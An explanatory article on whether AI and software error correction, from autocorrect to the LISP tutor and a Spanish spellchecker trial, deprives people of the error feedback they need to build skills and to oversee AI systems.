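# Does AI error correction starve people of the feedback they need to improve?

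## What an error teaches and how an assistant can remove the lesson

In AI error correction, software fixes people's mistakes as they work. Spelling correctors, coding assistants, writing tools and chatbots all do this, and older automation such as the autopilot does something similar. The finished work usually gets better. The effect on the person is less clear, because noticing a mistake shows people where their knowledge runs out, and they may never notice it if the software fixes it first.

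Many people suspect that this does harm. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28 with the polling company Gallup, and 62 percent agreed that AI makes people learn less. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported a survey of US health-care workers from June 2026 in which 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But opinion is weak evidence here, since people may fail to notice such a loss in themselves.

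### One misspelling, six ways to handle it

Suppose someone types "seperate" for "separate". An error signal is any information showing that something went wrong, and how much of it the writer gets depends on what the software or a teacher does next.

| Handling | What happens | What the writer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | "seperate" stays on the page. | Nothing for now. A reader may point it out later. |
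| Flag | A red line appears under the word. | That the spelling is wrong, but not what is right. |
| Prompt | A cue appears: "there is *a rat* in this word". | That the spelling is wrong, with practice in recalling the right one. |
| Visible correction | "separate" appears beside the crossed-out original. | Both the mistake and the right spelling. |
| Silent correction | The word changes to "separate" without notice. | Nothing about the mistake. The right spelling is there for anyone who looks. |
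| Substitution | The assistant writes the sentence, so no mistake occurs. | Nothing about the writer's own spelling. The sentence may serve as an example. |

Leaving a mistake alone and correcting it silently look the same to the writer at that moment. But a misspelling left in a job application can embarrass its author later, and *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), a review of research on feedback in teaching, treats an unexpected result as an implicit form of feedback. Silent correction removes that later feedback too.

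Telling people only that an answer is wrong teaches them little, at least when the task is to remember words. Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues (2005), in *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, had 258 people study 20 words of Luganda, a Ugandan language, with their English translations. People saw the list twice and then took two tests on it. After each answer, some saw nothing, some saw the word "correct" or "incorrect", and some saw the right translation. A week later they all took a final test with no feedback. For words that people had first got wrong, seeing the right answer raised recall at one week by 494 percent over no feedback, an increase that is possible only because recall without feedback was so low. Seeing "incorrect" helped no more than seeing nothing. After right answers, feedback of any kind made little difference.

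A writer who sees a red underline has an advantage over those participants, who could not look the word up or try again at once. But a second try does not guarantee learning. The Hechinger Report, describing research led by Van der Kleij on computerised feedback, explained that students whose answers the computer only marked wrong tended to click on other options until it accepted one. Some of them ended up knowing less than students who got no feedback.

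Prompts require more effort from the learner. Shute found that beginners may gain more from direct correction, and that hints may become more useful as their skills improve.

Visible correction may also help people remember the right answer. Experiments summarised by Metcalfe (2024) and co-authors have mostly found that people usually remember a right answer better if they first produce a wrong one and someone then corrects them. Early learning theorists had feared that making an error would entrench it. If the experimental finding holds for everyday work, substitution removes both the signal that the person made an error and the failed attempt that would have helped them remember the answer.

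Even when a system leaves the lesson available, a person may not use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the condition a system sets from the share of the thinking a person does under it. For example, one writer may accept twenty visible corrections without reading them, while another may notice a silent correction as it happens and look the word up.

### Why researchers take the help away

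With a good spelling corrector, a poor speller can hand in a page as clean as an excellent speller's. Their assisted performance (how well they do with the help) is equal even though their unassisted performance still differs. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says that people can work at a high level "because they're basically borrowing skills from the AI".

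Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations, and performance as what can be measured during practice or just after it. The two can move in opposite directions. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, described in the paper, students learning to find the volumes of four shapes solved more problems during practice if they worked on one shape at a time than if the shapes were mixed. A week later the mixed group did better, so the practice scores were a poor guide to which method worked better.

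AI help can mislead in the same way, as Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) found with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. Their 124 participants had to put six objects in order from five clues. Everyone worked unaided at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then unaided again. In the middle period, one group had no help, and the other two could give up a fraction of a point, smaller for one group than the other, to have a simulated assistant reveal where one object belonged. When Wu and colleagues predicted scores in the last period from scores in the middle one, they overestimated the people who had asked for help by 0.22 correct objects per minute and underestimated the others by 0.15. These errors are modest, given that the two sets of people averaged 3.42 and 3.86 in the last period. People also chose whether to ask, so the slower solvers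 may have asked more. It is fairer to compare the randomly formed groups. From the first period to the last, scores rose by 1.95 objects per minute in the group without AI and by 1.32 in the group that gave up less per request, a gap that passes only a lenient statistical test.

To compare results from different tests, researchers often convert them to an effect size, d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

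The standard deviation measures how spread out individual scores are. If it is 10 points and one group averages 4 points more than the other, d is 0.4. By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above roughly 66 percent of the other group.

An effect size is hard to interpret unless you know when people were tested. In a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) that Shute cites, feedback from computer-based teaching had a mean effect of 0.80 across 22 studies that tested people immediately, and 0.35 across 9 that tested them after a delay. The studies differed in other ways too, but the gap is a reason to prefer delayed tests.

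Trials of AI help have produced conflicting results, even when participants were tested without it. Fan contrasts trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which people who had used AI did worse when they later worked alone (d of about −0.42), with a trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised the unaided scores of 211 students by 0.27 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions, and the benefit among those who asked for explanations. People chose how to use the tool, so this pattern may partly reflect more motivated learners asking for explanations.

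Records of everyday use cannot settle the question because, as Fan points out, they contain tasks and outputs but no measure of what users can do alone. This is true even of the Anthropic Economic Index, which the AI company Anthropic builds from more than four million of its users' conversations.

### Never learning a skill and losing one

A child who has always had a corrector may never learn to spell "separate", which is a failure of skill formation. An adult who once knew the spelling may forget it after relying on a corrector, which is deskilling. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that AI assistants could cause both, because skills fade without use and learners who lean on help may not build them. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds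 mis-skilling, where a clinician learns a system's error and repeats it in later cases. Similarly, a child who trusted a corrector that always changed "separate" to "seperate" would learn the wrong spelling.

The distinction applies to each skill separately, so one person can be on both sides of it. Fan's example is a professional programmer learning an unfamiliar software library, who is an expert in most of the job but a beginner with that library. Researchers also need different evidence for each side. They can study skill formation by comparing beginners who learn with and without help, as in a recent trial with programmers. They can study deskilling only in people who already had the skill, and they need a measure of it from before the help arrived, as in a study of Polish endoscopists.

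People have trouble noticing either kind of loss in themselves. Macnamara and colleagues observe that someone who gives up a task altogether knows that the skill is getting rusty. But a surgeon who keeps operating with an AI assistant sees a run of successful operations and has little reason to suspect a decline. The same help that removes signals about individual mistakes can also hide the loss of skill.

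### Three claims that can fail separately

The idea that AI correction starves people of feedback, and leaves them worse at supervising AI, joins three claims:

1. Correction removes error signals.
2. Fewer error signals mean less skill.
3. Less skill means worse oversight, which is a person's checking of a system's work with the power to catch and stop errors.

Whether correction removes signals depends on which signals the person had before. Someone who writes alone with pen and paper gets very few signals, and a checker that flags mistakes or corrects them visibly adds some. Silent correction and substitution remove signals only where the person would otherwise have found out about the mistake.

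Losing some feedback may not harm skill, and sometimes improves it. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) noted that more frequent information about errors improves performance in training but can worsen it on a later test. In an experiment that Shute describes, people practising a timed movement learned their results after every trial, or only after every 5, 10 or 15 trials. Those who waited longer did worse in practice but better on a delayed test. One explanation is that learners come to depend on constant feedback and do worse without it. Pashler and colleagues looked for the same effect in vocabulary learning and did not find it, so it may apply more to movements than to facts. In two large meta-analyses that Shute discusses, about a third of the studies found that feedback harmed learning.

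People who lose a skill may also become worse at overseeing an AI system that performs it. A person who cannot spell "separate" will not object when the corrector inserts "desperate". *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a 2026 review of AI in the workplace, warns that workers whose skills have narrowed are less able to detect system errors. But people also miss errors that they are able to recognise. Macnamara and colleagues distinguish loss of skill from complacency, the failure to check a system that one trusts. Switching the system off ends complacency but does not immediately restore lost skill. An inspector who overlooks a machine's mistake may therefore still have the skill to recognise it and have only stopped checking.

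### A small model of noticed errors

The following model is an illustration of the claim that fewer signals mean less skill. Let e be a person's error rate, the share of tasks that contain a mistake. Let v be the chance that the person notices a given mistake, and r the fraction by which each noticed mistake lowers the error rate. On any one task the chance of a noticed mistake is v·e, and noticing it lowers the rate by r·e. The average fall per task is therefore r·v·e². For a person who starts at e0, the error rate after t tasks is approximately

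e = e0 / (1 + r·v·e0·t)

Suppose someone starts with mistakes in 30 percent of tasks (e0 = 0.30), cuts the rate by a tenth with each noticed mistake (r = 0.1) and does 100 tasks. If this person notices every mistake, about fourteen in all, the rate falls to 0.30/4, or 0.075. If the person notices one in ten, fewer than three in all, it falls only to 0.30/1.3, or about 0.23. If the person notices none, it stays at 0.30.

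In these terms, silent correction lowers v towards zero and visible correction raises it. Substitution stops t because the person no longer does the task.

In the model, the error rate falls steeply at first and then flattens, because a person who makes fewer mistakes has fewer to learn from. Errors in real practice follow a similar curve. *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* cites Newell and Rosenbloom's well-known rule that the error rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. After many tasks, the model above behaves like a special case of that rule. But learners can level off much sooner. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a 2026 study of Chinese classrooms, students practising the same musical pitch were right 65.6 percent of the time on the first attempt, 70.4 percent on the fifth and 72.7 percent on the thirtieth. If the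 model were fitted to the first and fifth attempts, it would predict an error rate of about 16 percent on the thirtieth. The actual rate was 27 percent, even though the students who kept going that long may have been keener.

The model also leaves out forgetting and treats every noticed mistake as equally instructive. The Luganda experiment suggests that r is close to zero when learners are told only "incorrect" and much larger when they are also given the right answer.

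The model's largest omission is learning that needs no mistake. People learn from their successes. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 experiment by Krueger in which people who kept studying a word list after they could recall all of it remembered more of it up to 28 days later. People also learn from correct examples. Lira and colleagues gave 2,238 people a short lesson in five principles of good professional writing. Some then practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles at once, some practised alone, and some did not practise. When they all rewrote a new letter without AI, those who had practised with the tool wrote better than those who had practised alone (d = 0.38), and they still did the next day. By then, those who had practised alone did not write measurably better than those who had not practised, as the model would predict for people with nobody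 to point out their mistakes. In a later experiment, people who only looked at a letter the AI had revised improved as much as those who practised with the tool. However, they had just had the lesson, so they knew what to look for, and the graders scored the letters on the same five principles.

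## Programming tutors that correct every step at once

In 1983, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University began building a program to teach the programming language LISP. The LISP tutor checked students' code almost symbol by symbol and stopped them at the first error. Later versions waited longer to step in or left students alone, so the researchers could compare these approaches. Students then took tests without the tutor's help, which makes the experiments a fair way to judge whether quick correction leaves students less skilled.

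### How the tutor followed a student

The tutor grew out of ACT, a theory of how people acquire skills. According to ACT, a skill consists largely of many small rules, each linking a goal to an action. One LISP rule is, roughly, to get the second item of a list by dropping the first item and taking the first of what is left. The tutor supervised people as they practiced using such rules. Anderson, Corbett and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Tutors* (1995), a review of ten years of this work, that people can learn facts by reading but acquire these rules only by using them.

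It held enough rules to solve each exercise itself, along with faulty rules that reproduced common mistakes. Each time a student typed a symbol, the program went through these steps:

1. Compare the symbol with those that the correct rules could produce at that point.
2. If one matches, display no comment and move the cursor to the next gap.
3. If none matches, look for a faulty rule that would produce the symbol, and display an explanation of that mistake.
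4. Delete the symbol and wait for the student to try another.
5. If the student makes the same kind of mistake three times, or two mistakes that the program does not recognise, supply the right step and explain it.

In one exercise, students wrote a function that turns the number 8 into the list (1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8) by counting down. At one point the list holds only 8, and the student has to add 7 to the front. A student who used the command `list` would get (7 (8)), a list inside a list. The tutor displayed this result next to the right one, (7 8), and advised the student to try another command that combines things, without naming it.

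That message combined a flag with a prompt. The tutor showed the right step only if the student asked for it or kept failing. Students knew about every mistake the tutor caught, and they had to enter the right step before they could go on. A chatbot that gives students a finished mathematics solution does not require them to enter any steps.

The tutor could also be too strict. In the same exercise, it corrected a student who started the counter at 1, although that would have been right in a function that counted up. The exercise was meant to give practice in counting down.

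In a short course in 1984, students with the tutor finished the exercises 30 percent faster than students in an ordinary LISP environment and did 43 percent better on a test. In a later laboratory trial, those with the tutor were 64 percent faster and scored 30 percent higher. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026) still attributes part of what such tutors achieve to guidance at each step. But comparing students with and without a tutor cannot show whether the speed of the correction mattered.

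### Four versions of the same tutor

In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program with the Lisp Tutor*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) gave each of 55 students in a course one of four versions of the tutor. The students used it for two lessons, with 20 exercises in all, and then took a test on paper.

| Version | What happened after a mistake | Minutes per exercise | Test score | Students' rating of their own learning (1 to 7) |
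|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | The tutor interrupted, explained the mistake, deleted it and waited for another try. | 4.6 | 55% | 5.4 |
| Flagging | The wrong code turned bold. Students chose when to fix it and whether to ask for an explanation. | 3.9 | 75% | 4.6 |
| On demand | Nothing happened until the student asked for a check. | 4.5 | 75% | 5.4 |
| No tutor | Nothing happened, though students could run their code to see if it worked. | 4.5 | 70% | 5.8 |

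The differences in time and test score were small enough to be due to chance. Absences and dropouts had left the groups unevenly matched, which may explain the immediate group's low score of 55 percent. Corbett and Anderson adjusted for students' scores later in the course, when everyone used the standard tutor, and still found no reliable difference. However, an experiment with about 14 people in each group will miss even a large effect (a d of 0.8) roughly half the time, so this is weak evidence that the versions taught equally well.

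According to the tutor's records, immediate feedback made students more accurate but slower. The first time an exercise called for a given rule, students in that group typed the right symbol 83 percent of the time, against about 60 percent in the other groups, and took 18.9 seconds, against 11.5 to 15.7. By the fifth time they were still more accurate and slower. Corbett and Anderson attributed this to caution, since the tutor reacted so strongly to each slip, and saw no sign that the students were learning the rules better.

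The same two researchers published a longer comparison with firmer results in 1991. According to Anderson and colleagues, each student used one of the four versions for five lessons, from the basics to recursion, in which a function calls itself. Test scores averaged 55 percent with immediate feedback, 55 percent with flagging, 58 percent with feedback on demand and 43 percent without feedback. The immediate group finished the exercises fastest, followed by the flagging group and then the on-demand group. Students without feedback took about three times as long as the immediate group and left a quarter of the exercises unsolved. In Corbett and Anderson's 2001 study of a successor, the ACT Programming Tutor, the immediate group again finished first, and the three groups with feedback did equally well on tests.

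In these results, immediate correction saved time and did not lower scores. This may be partly because students made little use of the freedom that the other versions gave them. In the five-lesson comparison, students whose mistakes turned bold fixed 80 percent of them right away, so they practised much as the immediate group did. But students with feedback on demand also scored about the same, even though in 90 percent of exercises they asked for none until they had a complete draft.

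Anderson's group changed its theory in response. An early version of ACT held that learners build a new rule from their memory of the steps that led to it, so leaving a mistake uncorrected for several minutes would make the rule harder to form. The later version holds that learners build rules from the finished solution, so the timing of a correction matters little as long as the student ends up with working code and understands it. The later version would also fit the finding by Lira and colleagues that people learned from a cover letter that AI had revised. It even allows that people could learn from silent correction if they study the result, but the tutor experiments did not test this, and even the students without a tutor could find out whether their code worked.

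In an earlier experiment, the group compared messages that explained each mistake with messages that only marked it. Students who got explanations made mistakes on 15 percent of steps, against 22 percent for the others, and fixed 65 percent of their mistakes on the first try, against 38 percent. But they did no better on tests, scoring 90 percent on a quiz straight afterwards, against 91 percent for the others, and 76 percent on the final exam, against 80 percent. Pashler's word learners had gained nothing from seeing "incorrect", but they had no second try, whereas the programming students kept working until they reached the right step.

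A study of a geometry tutor had a different result. Jean McKendree rewrote the tutor's messages to address particular gaps in students' knowledge, and students then did better both during practice and on the final test. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the amount of practice explains the difference. The LISP students did enough exercises to reach a high standard with or without explanations, so explanations only helped them reach it sooner. The geometry students had a fixed and fairly short course, so better messages helped them learn more in that time.

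### What students thought they had learned

Students in the 1990 experiment also rated how hard the exercises were on a scale from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 4.1 with immediate feedback to 2.8 without a tutor. The exercises were the same, so students seem to have judged difficulty by how often their mistakes were pointed out. Students without a tutor also rated their own learning highest, although their test scores were unremarkable.

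In the immediate-feedback group, students who thought they had learned more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). Among students without a tutor, the correlation was only 0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance. Corbett and Anderson concluded that students with immediate feedback judged their knowledge more realistically. The groups were so small that the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance, but the pattern is consistent with error signals helping people judge their own skill, whether or not they also improve it.

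Such knowledge affects whether people seek help. Only 3 of the 11 students with feedback on demand asked the tutor to check their code, and only 2 asked more than once. Corbett and Anderson suggested in their 2001 paper that students would need explicit guidance in using that kind of control over feedback.

### The steps that the tutor did itself

As well as correcting students, the standard tutor did some of the work for them. It laid out the template for each command and added the closing brackets, so students never practised these steps or had a chance to get them wrong. According to Anderson and colleagues, students who finished the course could choose the right commands but had some difficulty with LISP's syntax, the rules for writing commands down, when they took tests without the special editor.

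Here the same students learned to choose commands, which the tutor corrected, but stayed weak on syntax, which it handled for them. The comparison is informal because these are different skills. The harm also seems to have been modest, since Anderson and colleagues cite work suggesting that students pick up syntax without much trouble once they know the rest of the language.

### When later feedback worked better

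Another experiment from the same university, in the same year, found evidence against immediate correction. In *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, Schooler and Anderson (1990) taught beginners seven LISP commands for taking lists apart and putting them together. On the first day, some got feedback as soon as they entered a wrong command, and others only after completing the whole expression. On the second day, the tutor gave no feedback, although the LISP system still produced its own cryptic error messages. Schooler and Anderson ran the experiment three times, with about 32 people each time.

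| Experiment | Training time | Errors on day two | Share of those errors that people fixed unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Immediate group about 40% faster | 21 immediate, 23 delayed | 13% immediate, 17% delayed |
| Second | 1,390 seconds immediate, 1,699 delayed | 45 immediate, 22 delayed | 30% immediate, 45% delayed |
| Third | 1,713 seconds immediate, 1,795 and 2,239 in two delayed groups | 34 immediate, 18 delayed | 14% immediate, 34% delayed |

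In the first experiment, immediate feedback saved time and did no harm, as in the work with the full LISP tutor. But students in the delayed group had little chance to correct their own mistakes. Feedback appeared as soon as they completed an expression, before they could look it over, and the editor often made them retype correct parts to change a wrong one. They caught only 7 percent of their own mistakes during training. In the second experiment, the delayed group got feedback only after pressing a key to say the answer was finished, and they could easily replace single commands. They caught 37 percent of their mistakes during training, and the next day they made half as many mistakes as the immediate group.

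The third experiment casts some doubt on the idea that a delay helps only if people use it to check their work. Some people in it trained with the first experiment's awkward form of delay, and they too made far fewer errors on the second day than the immediate group. There were only eight of them, four for each form of the test, so it is hard to say which of the two results for that kind of delay was the fluke. The overall difference in errors was statistically significant in both the second and third experiments, but the immediate group's advantage in training speed was not.

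One of Schooler and Anderson's two explanations comes from research on movement, where people who get constant guidance can come to depend on it. A student who is told about every mistake immediately doesn't need to look for mistakes, and so gets no practice at finding them. An earlier adventure-game study by Lewis and Anderson fits this explanation. Players with immediate feedback became better at choosing the right move, while players with delayed feedback became better at noticing that they had gone wrong.

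The other explanation is that messages interrupt people's thinking. Schooler and Anderson recorded a student, RM, thinking aloud while trying to extract the second item from the list (q a r s). The solution is to take the tail of the list, (a r s), and then take the head of that, a. RM had apparently worked this out and typed `tail`. But LISP works from the inside out, so the command that acts last has to be typed first. The tutor's message gave `head` as the expected command. RM typed it without understanding why and then lost track of the plan. When a second message called for `tail`, RM typed that too, with no idea where the tutor's corrections were leading.

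RM stopped to work out why the line was right only after the finished version was on the screen. After that, RM solved the same kind of problem several times without error. RM could just as easily have entered the right answer and moved on to the next exercise without learning anything. When a tutor makes students enter the right step, as the LISP tutor did, they are sure to see it but may not understand it.

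In the third experiment, students in the delayed group solved the problems faster overall on the second day, but took longer over the first step of each. Schooler and Anderson think they were planning, a habit earlier work had found in good geometry students.

These results conflict less with those from the full LISP tutor than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Corbett and Anderson scored how much of a test students eventually got right after several lessons. Schooler and Anderson counted every mistake people made while working towards an answer, after a single day of training. A mistake that someone repairs may not lower the first score, but it adds to the second. Immediate correction may therefore teach people to write good code while leaving them less able to find faults in it. Finding faults is closer to what oversight requires, although these students were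 looking for their own mistakes rather than a machine's.

### Letting learners make a sensible mistake

Lee's 1992 experiment with a genetics tutor found a similar trade-off. Students given immediate feedback finished the training problems faster. Both groups did equally well on the kinds of problems they had practised, but students given delayed feedback did better on unfamiliar kinds.

In *Fostering the Intelligent Novice* (2005), Mathan and Koedinger argued that the important choice is what a tutor counts as a mistake, and that researchers were wrong to conclude from such results that feedback should come late. The LISP tutor compared students with an expert who never takes a wrong step. Mathan and Koedinger built a spreadsheet tutor that compared them with an "intelligent novice", a competent beginner who makes some reasonable mistakes but notices and fixes them.

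Suppose a student is calculating pay in a spreadsheet. The hourly wage is in cell B1, and the hours worked are in A3, A4 and A5. In B3 the student enters =A3\*B1, which gives the right answer. But when they copy the formula down a row, the spreadsheet shifts both references and produces =A4\*B2. Cell B2 is empty, so the pay comes out as zero. The student should have written =A3\*B$1, where the dollar sign keeps the second reference on row 1.

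A tutor modelled on an expert rejects a faulty spreadsheet formula as soon as the student enters it. The student learns that a dollar sign is missing but never sees what goes wrong without it. The intelligent-novice version lets the student copy the formula and see that it produces a zero. If the student does not react, the tutor helps them find the error and then fix it. In Mathan and Koedinger's trial, students who used this version learned more than students who were corrected at once.

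The result does not show that delay alone helps, because the novice version also coached students in finding and fixing errors and let them see the consequences of a bad formula. A tutor that merely waited before giving the same correction might have done no better than the expert version. The result suggests that a mistake can be worth leaving alone for a while if its effects will soon be visible and help is available, as with missing dollar signs in a spreadsheet. A fault that stays hidden for months would not meet the first condition.

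### How much help to give

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the general problem the "assistance dilemma" in 2007. A tutor that gives information keeps students from getting stuck or spending an hour on a misprint, but it also takes away the chance to work something out, which is often how people remember it. Withholding information has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Koedinger and Aleven pointed out that no existing theory could predict the best balance for a given learner and task, so designers had to find it by experiment.

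In Schooler and Anderson's second experiment, students given immediate feedback finished training 309 seconds faster than the delayed group but took 571 seconds longer on the next day's test. Over the two days, they spent more than four minutes longer in total. If the experiment had ended with the training, immediate feedback would have looked like the better method. In the five-lesson comparison with the full tutor, immediate feedback saved practice time without worsening test performance, so it was better on balance there.

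The kind of help may matter as much as the amount. *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?*, a 2025 analysis of records from a chemistry tutor, classified 1,169 messages sent to 61 new university students. Students improved faster with messages about whether a step was right, and more slowly with messages that explained the next step before they had made a mistake, which is a mild form of substitution. But struggling students may also receive more of these explanations, and records of ordinary use cannot show whether the explanations themselves slowed learning.

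Psychologists have also studied the timing of feedback in memory for facts. In a number of laboratory experiments, people who saw the right answers some time after a test later remembered more of them than people who saw them at once, which psychologists call the delay-retention effect. James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik reviewed 53 studies of feedback timing in 1988 and found that the setting made a large difference. Delayed feedback tended to work better in experiments where people learned the content of the test itself, but immediate feedback usually did better in studies with real classroom quizzes and materials. They concluded that delay helps only in special circumstances.

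Delayed feedback can help people remember facts, but the benefit may have little to do with correcting mistakes. In 2010 Troy Smith and Daniel Kimball tested people on trivia and showed them the answers either immediately or later. The delay made people more likely to retain answers they had got right the first time, but made almost no difference to whether they corrected wrong ones. Smith and Kimball attributed this to spacing, the well-known benefit of meeting the same material twice with a gap in between. Their result therefore does not support making people wait to learn of an error. The argument for waiting is that it gives people practice at finding errors, which a trivia quiz does not provide.

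### Mistakes that people are sure about

People are unlikely to search for a mistake when they feel certain of their answer. Yet once they see the right answer, they seem more likely to correct a confident mistake than a wrong guess, at least for facts. Psychologists call this hypercorrection. In 2001 Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe had people answer general-knowledge questions, rate their confidence in each answer and then see the right one. On a later test, people had corrected more of the mistakes they had been sure about than of their wrong guesses.

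Surprise is one likely reason, since people pay more attention to an answer that contradicts what they were sure of. Another is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well, so they can connect the right answer to more of what they already know. In both cases, the benefit depends on feedback, as it did in the studies that Metcalfe and co-authors summarised.

An outside signal therefore helps most with confident mistakes. A writer who is unsure how to spell "separate" may look it up anyway, but one who is certain that "seperate" is right will not. That writer would probably remember a visible correction, but if the software changes the word silently, they can go on believing their spelling is right.

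## Autocorrect and classroom recasts

Microsoft Word silently corrects some misspellings as soon as a writer finishes typing them. It underlines others in red and leaves the writer to choose the right spelling from a menu. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore (2021) used this difference to compare silent correction with flagging in a trial with students of Spanish, reported in *Can a ‘pedagogical’ spellchecker improve spelling accuracy in L2 Spanish?* Language teachers also correct people quietly, often by repeating a student's sentence without its mistake and carrying on with the lesson. Linguists call this a recast and have studied for decades what students learn from it.

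### Why noticing might matter

A writer loses little from silent correction if the mistake was only a slip. In 1967 the linguist Pit Corder distinguished performance errors, which people make although they know the right form, from competence errors, which they make because they don't. Someone who knows how to spell "separate" but hits the wrong key has nothing to learn from a red underline.

Ordinary spellcheckers suit native speakers, whose misspellings are often slips, better than they suit language learners. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore cite a 2005 analysis by Anne Rimrott and Trude Heift, who found that 80 percent of the misspellings in a collection of learners' German were competence errors, which come from not knowing the correct form. Word's spellchecker dealt successfully with only 52 percent of all the misspellings, and it did much worse with competence errors than with slips.

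Many researchers expect silent correction of competence errors to hinder learning because of the noticing hypothesis, Richard Schmidt's 1990 argument that people learn a feature of a language only if they consciously notice it. Merrill Swain added that learners benefit from noticing the gap between their own version and the correct one. Autocorrect replaces the writer's version with the correct one, so the writer can't compare the two unless they happen to see the word change.

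### The Spanish spelling trial

The 107 students in the trial were on summer courses at the University of Castilla-La Mancha in Spain. Their average age was 20, most spoke English as their first language, and they had four hours of Spanish lessons a day. Blázquez-Carretero and Woore assigned them at random to three groups, balanced for gender and level of Spanish. One group typed in Word. Another used a spellchecker designed for teaching, from UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university. The third used Notepad, a plain text editor with no spellchecker.

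On a Friday, all the students listened to 17 short Spanish sentences and typed them in Notepad. From Monday to Friday the next week, they typed 17 new sentences a day in their group's program, which took about ten minutes. On the following Monday, they took another test in Notepad, so the final scores measure unassisted performance.

Each set of sentences contained 26 target words that learners often misspell, each following a simple rule. The words changed each day, but the rules stayed the same. For example, Spanish words ending in *-ático* or *-ática* need an accent. The first test included *gramática*, the five practice days included *informática*, *asiático*, *democrático*, *diplomático* and *automático*, and the final test included *matemáticas*. Students therefore had to learn the rule, because remembering the practice words would not have been enough.

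Word autocorrected mistakes involving 13 of the 26 rules. For the other 13, it underlined the word and offered alternatives when the student right-clicked. The teaching spellchecker highlighted both kinds of mistake, gave the right spelling and explained the rule. If a student typed *differente*, for instance, Word changed it to *diferente* without comment, while the teaching spellchecker displayed the correct spelling, a note that no Spanish word contains *-ff-*, and three more examples.

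Of the 107 students, 82 took both tests, with 27 or 28 in each group. The table shows their average number of mistakes before and after the week of practice.

| Group | 13 words that Word autocorrects | 13 words that Word flags | All 26 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 6.8 → 5.7 | 4.5 → 2.8 | 11.7 → 8.4 |
| Teaching spellchecker | 6.3 → 3.2 | 4.6 → 1.5 | 11.0 → 4.7 |
| No spellchecker | 6.5 → 5.9 | 3.8 → 2.9 | 10.5 → 8.8 |

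Two of these figures differ from the published ones. For flagged words on the final test, the paper gives 1.5 mistakes for the Word group and 2.8 for the teaching spellchecker's group, but these seem to be swapped. With the published figures, the two halves add up to 7.2 mistakes for Word and 6.0 for the teaching spellchecker, but the paper's totals are 8.4 and 4.7. Swapping the figures gives 8.5 and 4.7. The paper also reports that the teaching spellchecker's group improved more on flagged words than the Word group, which makes sense only if the figures are swapped.

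Students with the teaching spellchecker made fewer than half as many mistakes after the week as before it. After adjusting for first-test scores, they did much better than the Word group (d = 0.88) and the group without a spellchecker (d = 1.08). The Word group did slightly better than the group without a spellchecker, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance (d = 0.19).

Students in the Word group made fewer mistakes on autocorrected words, down from 6.8 to 5.7, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .102, so chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in ten). They clearly improved on flagged words (d = 0.70, where d is the students' average change divided by the spread of their individual changes). The teaching spellchecker's users improved on both sets, with a d of 1.01 for the words that Word autocorrects and 1.12 for the words that it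 flags. The group without a spellchecker did not improve significantly on either.

Blázquez-Carretero and Woore suggested that autocorrect had kept students from noticing their mistakes, and that learners might do better to switch it off. Blázquez-Carretero's later paper, *Building a pedagogic spellchecker for L2 learners of Spanish*, again listed autocorrection among the drawbacks of ordinary spellcheckers for learners, along with misdiagnosed and overlooked mistakes.

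### How much the silence cost

The evidence against autocorrect is weaker than this advice suggests. A statistically significant improvement and a non-significant one may be about the same size, and Blázquez-Carretero and Woore did not test whether the gains in the two halves differed. Word users made 1.1 fewer mistakes on autocorrected words and 1.7 fewer on flagged words. But students without a spellchecker also improved, by 0.6 and 0.9, perhaps because of their daily lessons. Subtracting their gains leaves an improvement from Word of about 0.5 words in the autocorrected half and 0.8 in the flagged half, a difference of 0.3 words out of 13. These figures are rough because the published averages for the two halves of the first test do not quite add up to the totals.

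The two halves also tested different rules. Twelve of the 13 autocorrected rules concern accents, compared with five of the 13 flagged ones. Several of the flagged rules are easy to state and apply, such as the rule that Spanish has no *-mm-* or *-ss-*. All three groups made more mistakes on the autocorrected half at the start, so accents may be harder. Even students without a spellchecker improved more on the flagged half, where they cut their mistakes by about a quarter, compared with a tenth on the autocorrected half.

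It is fairer to compare different groups on the same words. On words that Word autocorrects, users of the teaching spellchecker made 3.1 fewer mistakes after the week, while Word users made 1.1 fewer. So students could learn these rules in five short sessions, but Word users mostly did not. However, the teaching spellchecker also explained the rules, and its users also improved more on words that Word flags, making 3.1 fewer mistakes against 1.7. Its advantage over Word was therefore 2.0 mistakes on autocorrected words and 1.4 on flagged words. Most of this advantage seems to have come from something other than alerting users to mistakes that Word corrects without telling them, and the explanations are the most likely cause.

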